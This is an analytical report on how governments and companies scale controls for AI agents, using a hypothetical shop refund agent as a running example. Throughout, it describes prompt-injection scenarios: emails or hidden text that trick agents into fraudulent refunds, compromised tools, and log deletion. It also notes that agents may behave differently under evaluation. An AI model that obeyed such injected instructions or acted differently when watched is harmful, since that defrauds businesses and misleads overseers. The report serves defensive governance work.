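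The team tested the format on 13 documented open-source agents, including coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, document-retrieval agents, and multi-agent systems. They filled in an inventory for each agent, then used 52 scenarios in 14 categories to check whether the inventory contained the facts a reviewer would need to notice a risk. The inventories covered every applicable category, while a software bill of materials, the usual list of a program's components, covered 10.5%. This result was close to guaranteed, because the same team chose the fields and the scenarios, and they did not attack any of the agents.

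The risk score runs to 100 and combines autonomy, the tier of the agent's most powerful tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. The 13 agents averaged 53.5. Only AutoGPT, at 71.0, reached the High band, and none was Low or Critical. Yet seven agents combined an autonomy level of A3 or above with a tool in tier T4 or T5, and the team singled out all seven for priority review. A company that reserved strong controls for the High band would have applied them to only one agent.

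Most of these agents would have trouble meeting the demand for reliable logs. Their auditability scores averaged below 35 out of 100, even for the coding agents. The scores combine what an agent logs, how long it keeps the logs, how hard they are to alter, whether anyone controls changes to its prompts, and whether anyone can verify its tools and origin. With scores this low, investigators might be unable to tell whether a harmful payment came from a hidden instruction, a changed prompt or an ordinary mistake.

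The inventory also helps detect changes. The team made 33 alterations to the 13 inventories, such as adding a tool, raising autonomy, disabling logging or removing an approval step, and the comparison program identified all of them correctly. The program can detect only changes to facts recorded in the inventory. If the shop gave its agent a tool for changing delivery addresses and updated the inventory, the program would flag the new tool. It would flag a rise in the refund limit from $200 to $5,000 only if the inventory included the amount.

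For the refund agent, the rule on outside communication would require approval before each email and a list of permitted domains. The list would be of little use because the shop's customers write from every major email provider. The rule for high autonomy would apply if the shop placed its payment tool in T4 or T5. But the shop could argue that it already meets this rule's requirement for human approval because staff approve refunds above $200. The fifty fraudulent $199 refunds would then still go through.

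## Singapore's risk factors and the tiers companies built from them

The Cloud Security Alliance's risk score measures only how bad a failure could be. Singapore's framework for agents also covers how likely a failure is, but it doesn't turn these factors into a score or a level. Each company decides how much risk to accept and which controls would reduce the risk to that amount.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the framework in Davos on January 22, 2026, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5. The new version includes case studies in which companies describe how they control their agents. Some of these companies sort their agents or tasks into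 tiers, although IMDA does not prescribe any.

### Likelihood and impact

IMDA lists factors that raise the impact of a failure and factors that raise its likelihood.

| Factors that raise impact | Factors that raise likelihood |
|---|---|
| Work that tolerates few errors | Freedom to choose the steps instead of following a set procedure |
| Access to sensitive data | Complex tasks |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Exposure to external systems, which may contain malicious text |
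| Permission to change things, and a wide range of actions | An outside supplier that the company can't fully observe or control |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | Several agents that interact, or feedback loops |

Separating the two columns helps a company choose controls. Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a fixed procedure that allows payment only after the warehouse has logged the return. Wrong refunds become less likely, but each one costs as much as before. A daily limit of $1,000 on total refunds caps the daily loss without making mistakes less frequent. A manager who knows only that the agent is "high risk" can't tell which of these controls the shop is missing.

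Limits on impact matter more when someone is attacking the agent, because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email independently had a 2% chance of extracting a refund, an attacker who sent 100 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A control that cut the chance per email to 1% would still leave the attacker a 63% chance.

External access appears in both columns because receiving and sending information both create risks. Reading strangers' emails makes it more likely that someone will manipulate the refund agent, and sending emails lets it leak customers' data. The shop would need to screen incoming messages and restrict whom the agent can email.

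IMDA lists autonomy only under likelihood. It defines autonomy by an agent's instructions and by how closely people are involved, but the risk factor covers only the instructions. Leaving out human involvement avoids the same circularity that ExxonMobil's framework avoids, because the company assesses the risk before deciding how much approval to require.

But a lack of supervision can also raise impact. The first fraudulent refund costs the shop $199, and the loss grows to $9,950 because nobody is watching the next forty-nine. IMDA acknowledges elsewhere that agents may act too fast for people to stop them, and that one error can spread through later steps. A company that filled in the two columns literally might miss the effect of supervision on impact.

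For human involvement, IMDA turns Feng and colleagues' five user roles into four degrees.

| Degree | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as making a payment; the person can also take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
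| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though people may audit the actions later |

The refund agent fits the description of the third degree almost word for word. IMDA does not specify how much risk would justify moving it to a higher or lower degree, so the company has to decide.

### Limits that software enforces

Once a company has chosen a suitable use for an agent, IMDA recommends limiting the agent's tools and data, its autonomy, and its area of impact. With tools and data, for example, a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need to search the whole web. Limits on autonomy make the agent follow a written procedure. Limits on the area of impact include doing risky work, such as running code, in a self-contained environment, and having a way to take a faulty agent offline.

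IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a tool, the company should block the tool instead of telling the agent to avoid it. Where a company has to rely on a weaker control, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

A joint test by Google and three Singapore agencies supports this preference. The testers had an agent operate a computer to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, and they included malicious chatbots that put instructions in their replies. The agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a chatbot told it to. The suggested remedies are a list of permitted websites or better prompts. The list is stronger because it would work even when the agent had been fooled.

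Unlike the refund agent, the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, must work within terms set before each monthly run. The human resources director decides which employee records it may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. A secure hardware environment checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. Salaries and bank details stay inside that environment, so the agent cannot reveal them even if someone manipulates it.

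A ceiling on the total is easier to set for payroll than for refunds, because Terminal 3 knows roughly what its salaries will add up to. The shop's refunds might triple after a faulty batch of kettles, so the shop would need a higher ceiling or an employee who could raise it when refunds jump.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, controls what goes into an agent instead. It runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information, but treats Howard, an agent that answers outsiders' questions, as riskier. Howard gets a dataset selected for it, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. The company expects to drop the vetting as Howard improves. At the shop, such vetting would take much of the time the agent was meant to save, and an employee could overlook instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

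Companies can also limit exposure by introducing agents gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave agentic coding assistants to its developers in October 2025. At first, developers could use the assistants only on lower-risk systems and without the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. GovTech used that phase to build central logging and a list of approved connections before offering the assistants to other agencies. Limiting the assistants to lower-risk systems reduced the impact of mistakes, and training a small group of developers made mistakes less likely.

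IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person, department or supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may approve refunds of up to $100 could not set up an agent that pays refunds of $200.

### Approval, and checking that it works

IMDA suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

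- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The third kind covers cases that a fixed list of dangerous actions would miss, such as the fortieth $150 refund in an hour, when a single refund of that size would be routine. IMDA also suggests rate limits on tools and an alert when an agent calls a tool too often within a set time.

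The fourth lets users add limits to those the company has set. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives them more freedom. By default, it reads files without asking and requests approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. But a user or organisation can relax these settings for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, to avoid frequent approval requests. A user who misjudges a project's risk can therefore remove protection that the default would have provided.

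IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and that a person reviewing a plan should be able to edit it instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for the decision. If the approval system fails or the approver can't be reached, the agent should not proceed.

Companies can check whether approvers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an action (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping and a short response time may indicate fatigue. It also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

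A low override rate could mean that employees approve proposals without checking them, or that the agent is nearly always right. Response times help distinguish the two. An employee who approves a $250 refund in two seconds almost certainly didn't open the order. But a slow approval doesn't prove that the employee checked the order, because they may have been away from their desk. A more direct test would be to mix in a few proposals known to be wrong, as some guidance for financial firms recommends.

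### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used an agent to replace the commercial system that handled its employees' IT requests. Before the launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
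|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low severity and fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket once the user confirms its proposal; a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks |
| 2, moderate severity and partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
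| 3, high severity and hard to reverse | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos classifies the work instead of the agent, so one agent can have a lot of freedom with some tickets and none with others. This avoids the problem Reavis raised of assigning one level to an agent whose actions deserve different levels. The tiers also lead directly to controls, unlike IMDA's list of factors.

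The tiers in the table can overlap. A request for access to the finance folder is Tier 1 as an access request, but granting it changes a permission, which is Tier 3. Dayos may have a rule for such tickets, but another company that copied the table would have to write its own.

Tier 1 also depends on what counts as reversible. Dayos reasons that errors there do no lasting damage because every action can be undone. That is true when a password reset locks out the wrong employee. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, however, the company can change it again but can't retrieve the emails the impostor has read. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. In the Alliance's terms, this is a reversible action with an irreversible consequence, so a company that assigned tiers by consequence might move password resets to Tier 2.

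The third question could lead companies to give the agent either more or less autonomy. If nobody can realistically review a type of ticket, one company might let the agent handle it alone, while another might keep the agent away from it. The tier descriptions mention only severity and reversibility, so they don't make clear which choice is right.

Dayos scored the ticket types in advance, but its agent reads each incoming ticket and decides how urgent and complex it is. An employee, or someone posing as one, might word a risky request to look routine. Following AWS's advice to let fixed rules make the final decision about an action's risk would help. For example, software could refuse every permission change, whatever type the agent assigned to the ticket.

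### MSD's review paths and OCBC's advisers

The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of "agency". It bases the levels on what an agent can do, what data it can use and how people oversee it, so each level combines the properties that IMDA separates.

MSD's levels determine how much review an agent gets. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick, light process, and those in the middle go through the company's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels need a review by the team responsible for the company's overall technology design, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as the agents run, and will not enable those levels until the software is in place.

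A review path is easier to standardise than a set of controls. MSD can apply the same five levels to an agent that drafts clinical trial documents and one that checks their quality, and the reviewers can choose different protections for each. But an engineer would not know what to build from the level alone.

MSD has a separate rule for agents that come with other companies' software. By default, these agents may work only within that software, because the vendors may not have tested them on actions that involve other systems. This rule limits an agent's reach without requiring MSD to rate its autonomy, which may be hard for a buyer to judge.

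OCBC, a Singapore bank, takes a simpler approach in a system used by its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore. The system's agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents from customers, then draft a memo explaining where a customer's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. None can decide whether to accept a customer. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, and approve the final memo.

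The agents only advise and can't open an account themselves, so the danger is that a reviewer trusts a wrong draft. Customers supply the documents and have an interest in the outcome, so a dishonest one could hide instructions in a tax filing telling the model to describe the income as verified. OCBC's review after the document stage is useful because the reviewer can still compare the agents' figures with the originals. A reviewer who saw only the finished memo would be less likely to notice the false claim.

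These are the companies' own accounts, and they contain little evidence that the controls work. Dayos reports that it retired its old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence costs, but not how many tickets the agent got wrong or what the audits found. MSD gives no results, and OCBC gives its aims (more consistent analysis and less manual work) but no measurements. Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, reports that it cut one customer's task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. That figure measures speed, which a company could achieve as easily with weak controls as with strong ones.

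### The security addendum

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which shares its initials with the Cloud Security Alliance, covers agents in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its general 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency released a draft for public consultation in October 2025 (CSA, 2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's addendum on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), it announced the final version on June 17, 2026, and the measures are voluntary. IMDA's framework, last updated on June 5, 2026, still refers readers to the draft.

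IMDA recommends the draft for two methods of finding where an agent needs controls. In threat modelling, a team works out the specific steps an attacker might take. In taint tracing, it maps the system's workflows and follows untrusted data through them.

The refund agent's map would be a short path from a stranger's email through the model to the payment tool, which the model can call. The team could put a control anywhere along that path, such as software that checks the warehouse's records before each payment, without deciding how autonomous the agent is.

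Tracing identifies the places that need protection, so two teams can discuss the same path even if they would protect it differently. One might filter the emails, while the other might require approval for payments.

### GovTech's register of risks

GovTech's framework starts from an agent's capabilities, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) divide into three groups in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work to other agents, interaction capabilities include searching the internet and making business transactions, and operational capabilities include running code and managing files. The framework uses capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same job and one tool may do several.

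A company uses the framework in four steps:

1. It lists the agent's capabilities and looks up the associated risks in a register. Some risks apply to every agent because they come from its basic components and design.
2. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
3. It keeps the risks that reach its own minimum on both ratings.
4. It applies the controls listed for those risks.

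The controls are grouped into three levels by importance, which are unrelated to autonomy levels. Level 0 controls are compulsory, companies should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two imaginary agents. One searches the web and writes research reports. The other builds simple web apps for people who can't program.

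| | Research agent | App builder |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that could apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood | 4 | 3 |
| Risks that need controls | 10 | 25 |

The research agent's ten risks lead to 17 controls. The app builder needs many more, partly because it can do more and partly because its company is more cautious. A risk rated 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood would require controls at the app builder's company but not at the research agent's, even if both ran identical agents. Khoo and colleagues intend this, since companies differ in how much risk they will accept. But the register therefore can't serve as a control baseline unless a regulator or industry also sets the minimum ratings.

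They criticise another proposal, which adds controls when an agent crosses thresholds of authority and autonomy. They object that its dimensions are hard to quantify and its thresholds are hard to calibrate, but their own ratings and minimums have much the same weakness.

For the refund agent, one impact rating can determine whether the shop has to address a risk. The agent has the capability for business transactions, and the obvious risk is that someone manipulates it by email into paying. Suppose the shop rates the likelihood as 5 and the impact as 2, because a single refund costs at most $199. If the minimum impact is 3, the shop can exclude the risk and need not add any control for it. If the shop considers fifty refunds at once and rates the impact as 3, it has to keep the risk in its assessment.

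Approval can also shorten the list of capabilities. The framework defines "official communication" as publishing messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight. If staff approved every email, the refund agent would no longer have that capability, and the assessment would leave out the risks attached to it. The shop would need to record that the shorter list depends on the approval step, as it would for a low score under the Alliance's formula.

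Khoo and colleagues recognise that two capabilities can create a risk together, and they count such risks among those that may remain after a company has applied the controls. The main problem with the refund agent is that it both reads strangers' emails and makes payments, so strangers may be able to influence the payments. Each capability would be much safer without the other.

The material for GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* is free online, on a site last updated in August 2025. The register in the paper is a draft with a tentative list of controls, and the team leaves testing both to future work. GovTech also built a tool to help companies apply the framework. According to *ARCvisor* (2025), the paper about the tool, compliance otherwise depends on improvised spreadsheets, manual audits and undocumented processes, which produce errors and inconsistent results.

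### Two shops with the same refund agent

Suppose two shops run identical refund agents, each handling 100 small refunds a day, and both use Dayos's questions to apply IMDA's framework.

| Question | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is a mistake? | Low: one refund costs at most $199 | Moderate: an attacker could obtain many refunds |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes: the shop can charge the customer again | Only partly: the customer may have closed the card |
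| Is review realistic? | No: 100 checks a day would defeat the purpose | Yes: at a minute each, they take less than two hours |
| Result | Tier 1: the agent pays alone, with an audit every two weeks | Tier 2: the agent proposes each refund, and an employee approves it |

Both shops read the questions correctly, but they disagree about whether to judge one refund or a series of them, how hard it is to recover money, and how much staff time is worth spending.

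If the fifty fraudulent emails arrived at the first shop, an auditor who checked a random tenth of the refunds would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one fraudulent refund. But the shop could have lost the $9,950 almost two weeks before the audit. At the second shop, an employee would see the claims before paying them and would have a good chance of noticing that fifty were for the same amount.

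IMDA's text supports both approaches. It lists payments and outgoing communications as irreversible actions that may need approval. This favours the second shop, and would even have an employee approve the agent's emails. But IMDA also describes an agent that operates while a human approves, and this can mean approving only payments above a set amount, as the first shop does. IMDA leaves each company to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

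The shops would probably agree on much of the rest. Both would enforce the $200 limit in software, give the agent access to order records and little else, log its actions, test it before launch and introduce it gradually. An auditor could check all of these measures. Firms using the framework are therefore more likely to adopt similar engineering measures than to agree on when a person must approve an action, although IMDA reports no trial in which separate firms assessed the same agent.

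The two shops might also treat later changes differently. IMDA recommends a light review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for material changes, such as a new model or an adjustment to autonomy. Adding a tool for changing delivery addresses would clearly call for some review, because IMDA lists changes to tools as a trigger. But the shops could disagree about raising the refund limit from $200 to $5,000. One could call it an adjustment to autonomy, since the agent would make larger payments without asking, and the other could treat it as a routine settings change.

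## Government rules that scale controls without autonomy levels

Under Singapore's framework, each company judges its own risk, so two shops with identical refund agents can choose different controls. Other governments also scale controls without sorting agents into autonomy levels. Six cyber security agencies ask companies to classify each action an agent can take. US federal standards start from the damage a breach could do, and the EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose.

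### Classifying actions instead of agents

On May 1, 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this is the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on agents.

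The agencies ask companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then apply "appropriate safeguards". This suits an agent with administrator rights on live servers, because the same agent can check whether a server is running, which needs little protection, and delete a customer database, which needs a lot.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. An autonomy level would apply to the whole request, but a company that classified each action separately could allow the patch and hold the deletion. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

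The agencies also want a person to approve actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. These examples fit consequence reversibility better than action reversibility. Engineers can usually restart a system after a reset, but they can't undo the downtime's effects on customers. But the agencies don't define reversibility, so a company could choose either meaning.

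"Likelihood" is unclear too. It could mean how likely the agent is to take an action or how likely the action is to cause harm. The refund agent is certain to pay refunds every day, while the chance that a refund is wrong depends on the agent's accuracy and on who writes to the shop.

### Approval by other agents

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. Agents can check thousands of requests without getting tired, which leaves people with fewer to review.

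The benefit depends on the agents making different mistakes. The attacker in the earlier example sends 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of fooling the agent, and so has an 87% chance of at least one success. If a second agent must agree and its errors are independent, the chance falls to about 4%. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same email, whatever fools one will often fool the other, and the chance could stay close to 87%.

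The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". They recommend checking critical facts against more than one source and giving agents separate roles. The shop could show its second agent the warehouse's record of returned goods and the proposed payment, but not the customer's email. Instructions hidden in the email would then reach the second agent only if the first one passed them on.

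The designer or operator of the system decides when an action needs human approval. The agent never does, because a malicious email could mislead it. The agencies also want agents to stop and call for a person in uncertain cases, so an agent may ask for more approval than the rules require, but not less. The agencies don't address what happens if the designer and the operator disagree, for example if a vendor recommends approval for refunds above $100 and the shop prefers $200.

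They also give no thresholds, monetary or otherwise, for moderate or high stakes. The advice to classify actions and the advice on who should approve them are in different parts of the document, and nothing connects them. A company has to decide whether a low-impact but irreversible action, such as sending a routine email, counts as low or moderate stakes.

### Low-risk tasks and high-impact actions

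The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would make some of their other advice unnecessary, because an agent limited to such tasks would have no high-stakes actions to approve. Yet they wrote the guidance partly for operators of critical infrastructure, and they note that agents already support mission-critical work.

One explanation is that a low-risk task can involve a high-impact action. For example, clearing temporary files is low-risk, but an agent with permission to delete files could delete the wrong folder. The agencies recommend controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier activities by itself, which supports this explanation.

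Another reading is that the restriction is temporary. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature. The controls for high-stakes actions would then apply to later deployments. But "only" is stricter than "begin with", and a company that wants an agent to make payments today could cite the more convenient wording.

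Separating tasks from actions makes better sense of the document, because it gives the approval rules a use now. It also means a company should judge an agent by the worst action its tools allow, even if its assigned tasks are modest.

The agencies suggest considering simpler options before using an agent, including dropping a process that isn't worth automating. Ordinary software could refund every order that the warehouse has marked as returned. The shop would still need people or an agent to handle unusual complaints, but the wording of an email could not make that software issue a refund.

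### Widening autonomy and taking it back

Like AWS, the agencies recommend phased deployment. A company might start an agent in a sandbox or with restricted tools, widen its access and autonomy as evaluations go well, and withdraw them after failures. Software can do some of this withdrawal automatically, removing permissions as soon as the agent behaves unexpectedly.

Huang's rule against increasing autonomy and capabilities at the same time would be a useful addition. If the shop removed an approval step and added a tool in the same week, it might not know which change to undo when something went wrong.

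The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, which makes good evaluation results weaker evidence than they look. A failed test is therefore a better reason to withdraw autonomy than a passed test is to extend it.

Two of their scenarios show how an agent can become more dangerous without becoming more autonomous. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

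In the other example, an attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to a customer support agent, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A shop could set its refund agent's limits carefully and still lose money through a connected agent. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and separating agents from one another.

In its announcement of the guidance, CISA (2026) describes restricting access as a way to limit autonomy. Strictly speaking, restricting access limits an agent's action space, since a read-only agent may still work without supervision. The advice is sound, but a company that took the wording literally might think narrow access makes human approval unnecessary.

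### How US federal baselines already scale

US federal agencies were scaling security controls by risk long before anyone sold AI agents. Under FIPS 199, a standard from 2004, an agency asks how much harm would follow if a system lost any of three properties:

- confidentiality, if someone saw information they had no right to see
- integrity, if someone altered or destroyed information without authority
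- availability, if people could not use the system or its information when they needed it

Each property gets a rating of low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, or high for a severe or catastrophic one. A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets the system's overall level at the highest of the three ratings. A system that publishes storm warnings might be low for confidentiality, because anyone may read them. But a false warning could lead to deaths, so the system might be high for integrity, which would make its overall level high.

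That level determines which controls the agency starts with from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue known as SP 800-53. Ross and Pillitteri describe a baseline of controls for each level. Least privilege, for example, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Agencies can then tailor the baseline to their circumstances.

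These baselines list the controls for each level, which the Cloud Security Alliance's tiers only outline. Two agencies that agree on a system's level start from the same list, and an auditor can see what each agency changed. The level depends on the harm a breach could do, which also avoids the circularity of many autonomy levels.

But the rating depends little on how the system makes decisions. Suppose two agents can pay the same invoices from the same account, but only one needs a person's approval for each payment. Both would probably get the same rating under FIPS 199, and the baseline would not require the agency to add approval for the other agent. The catalogue contains a control called dual authorization, which requires two people to approve certain actions, but none of the three baselines includes it.

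FIPS 199 doesn't apply to private shops, but a shop could use the same method. The refund agent might be moderate for confidentiality because it reads customers' addresses, moderate for integrity because tampering could trigger false payments, and low for availability because staff could answer emails themselves, so its overall level would be moderate. The standard distinguishes minor, significant and major financial losses without giving amounts, so a $9,950 fraud might count as minor for a large retailer but not for a small shop.

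### NIST's unfinished overlays for agents

NIST plans to adapt its controls to AI through overlays. An overlay typically starts from a baseline set of controls, then adds, removes or adjusts controls for a particular technology or use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that launched the project, lists separate use cases for single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, generative AI, predictive AI and AI development.

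NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines single-agent and multi-agent systems without setting levels of autonomy. It describes both as making decisions autonomously and pursuing complex goals with limited human supervision. A multi-agent system also has several agents that coordinate their actions. An agent that needs approval for every step doesn't fit either definition well.

Assessors can count agents more easily than they can rate autonomy, although the count can change because some agents create others while they run. But the count is a poor guide to how strict the controls should be. An agent with administrator rights on live servers needs stricter controls than two agents that draft and proofread a newsletter, even though only the pair is a multi-agent system.

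The number of agents is more useful for choosing the type of control. When a system has several agents, they need ways to authenticate one another, and investigators need logs that show which agent caused an error. Splitting the refund agent into one agent that reads emails and another that pays would add these requirements, but it could still make the shop safer. The Five Eyes agencies recommend separating functions this way.

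NIST's web page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no draft overlay for agents as of its last update on October 20, 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because a September executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The newest draft on the page is still an outline, dated January 2026, and covers predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data.

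In that outline, NIST (2026) places agents in the last of five planned volumes. It planned to publish drafts of the first two by June 2026, but neither is on the project page. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. So a company that deploys an agent now has to adapt the general controls itself.

The outline does show what an overlay would look like. Its entry for least privilege notes that the moderate baseline already includes this control, then says that an organisation applying it to predictive AI should identify the minimum access that users, services, models and data pipelines need. An equivalent entry for agents could cover each tool an agent can call.

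NIST starts by assuming that every AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation already uses the moderate baseline. It has asked for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption. If NIST keeps the assumption, the overlay would adapt the controls to agents without specifying what to add for a high-impact agent or drop for a low-impact one. NIST describes the overlays as optional, and organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

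NIST has made more progress on describing attacks. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and mitigations, with comments open until December 18. It organises attacks by factors such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy could help a company work out which controls would stop a particular attack, but it does not provide a baseline.

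### What companies told NIST about oversight

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public how to secure AI agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published on January 12, 2026, invited comments until March 9. The questions covered threats, ways to measure security, and ways to restrict and monitor an agent's access to the systems around it.

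According to Wallsten and Lam, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft asked for additions specific to agents.

ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta wanted human oversight to increase with autonomy and stakes. Docusign described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. This example is concerning mainly because of the stakes, since few people would mind if an equally autonomous agent renewed a $10 subscription without asking. Docusign sells software for signing agreements, so it has a commercial interest in checkpoints.

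Respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. A company can adopt all of these without assigning the agent an autonomy level.

Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Others cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. If attackers can do that, approval by other agents should not be the only check on a payment, because those agents rely on models too.

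The App Association, a trade group, warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the resources of a giant cloud company. The same concern applies to the Five Eyes guidance, which recommends continuous monitoring, several independent monitoring systems and regular attack exercises. A six-person business is unlikely to do all this for one AI agent that handles refunds, and the guidance does not specify what such a business could safely leave out.

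### Bank examiners and the volume of work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on November 4, 2026. OCC (2026) suggests that a bank could apply stricter controls to agents whose failure or misuse could have worse consequences. A bank may classify an agent by those consequences, by how much decision-making the bank has handed over to it, and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

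The OCC's framework does not create enforceable requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its illustrative risk tiers draw on many factors besides autonomy, such as reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions.

The OCC also suggests adjusting human involvement to the volume of work, which most of the other schemes leave out. That would give an examiner a reason to consider fifty $199 refunds together instead of one at a time.

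The OCC distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who could watch refunds but not stop them would not meet that description of active monitoring.

But human oversight is part of the classification, so the circularity can return if a bank puts an agent in a lower class because staff approve its payments.

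### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. But the Act does not define a scale of autonomy or specify how much oversight a given level requires.

A system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects applicants by itself would normally both fall under Article 14, but the second would need stronger oversight because it acts with more autonomy.

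The Act divides the oversight measures between the provider (roughly, the vendor) and the deployer. The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A hiring agent's vendor might build a screen that shows the reasons for each rejection and tell the employer to have a recruiter review the rejections. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

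Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unusual behaviour, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 14 also requires the provider to help them stay aware that they may trust the system too much. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This unusually precise rule applies to one use of AI, whatever the system's level of autonomy.

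The division of duties is harder to apply when the deployer can change how an agent works. The provider has to identify the measures before selling the system, but an employer might later switch off the review of rejections. A cautious provider could plan for the most autonomous setting it offers or prevent employers from switching off the review.

The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would delay them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

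ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI, assigns duties by role, such as developer or system operator, and does not vary them by how autonomous the system is.

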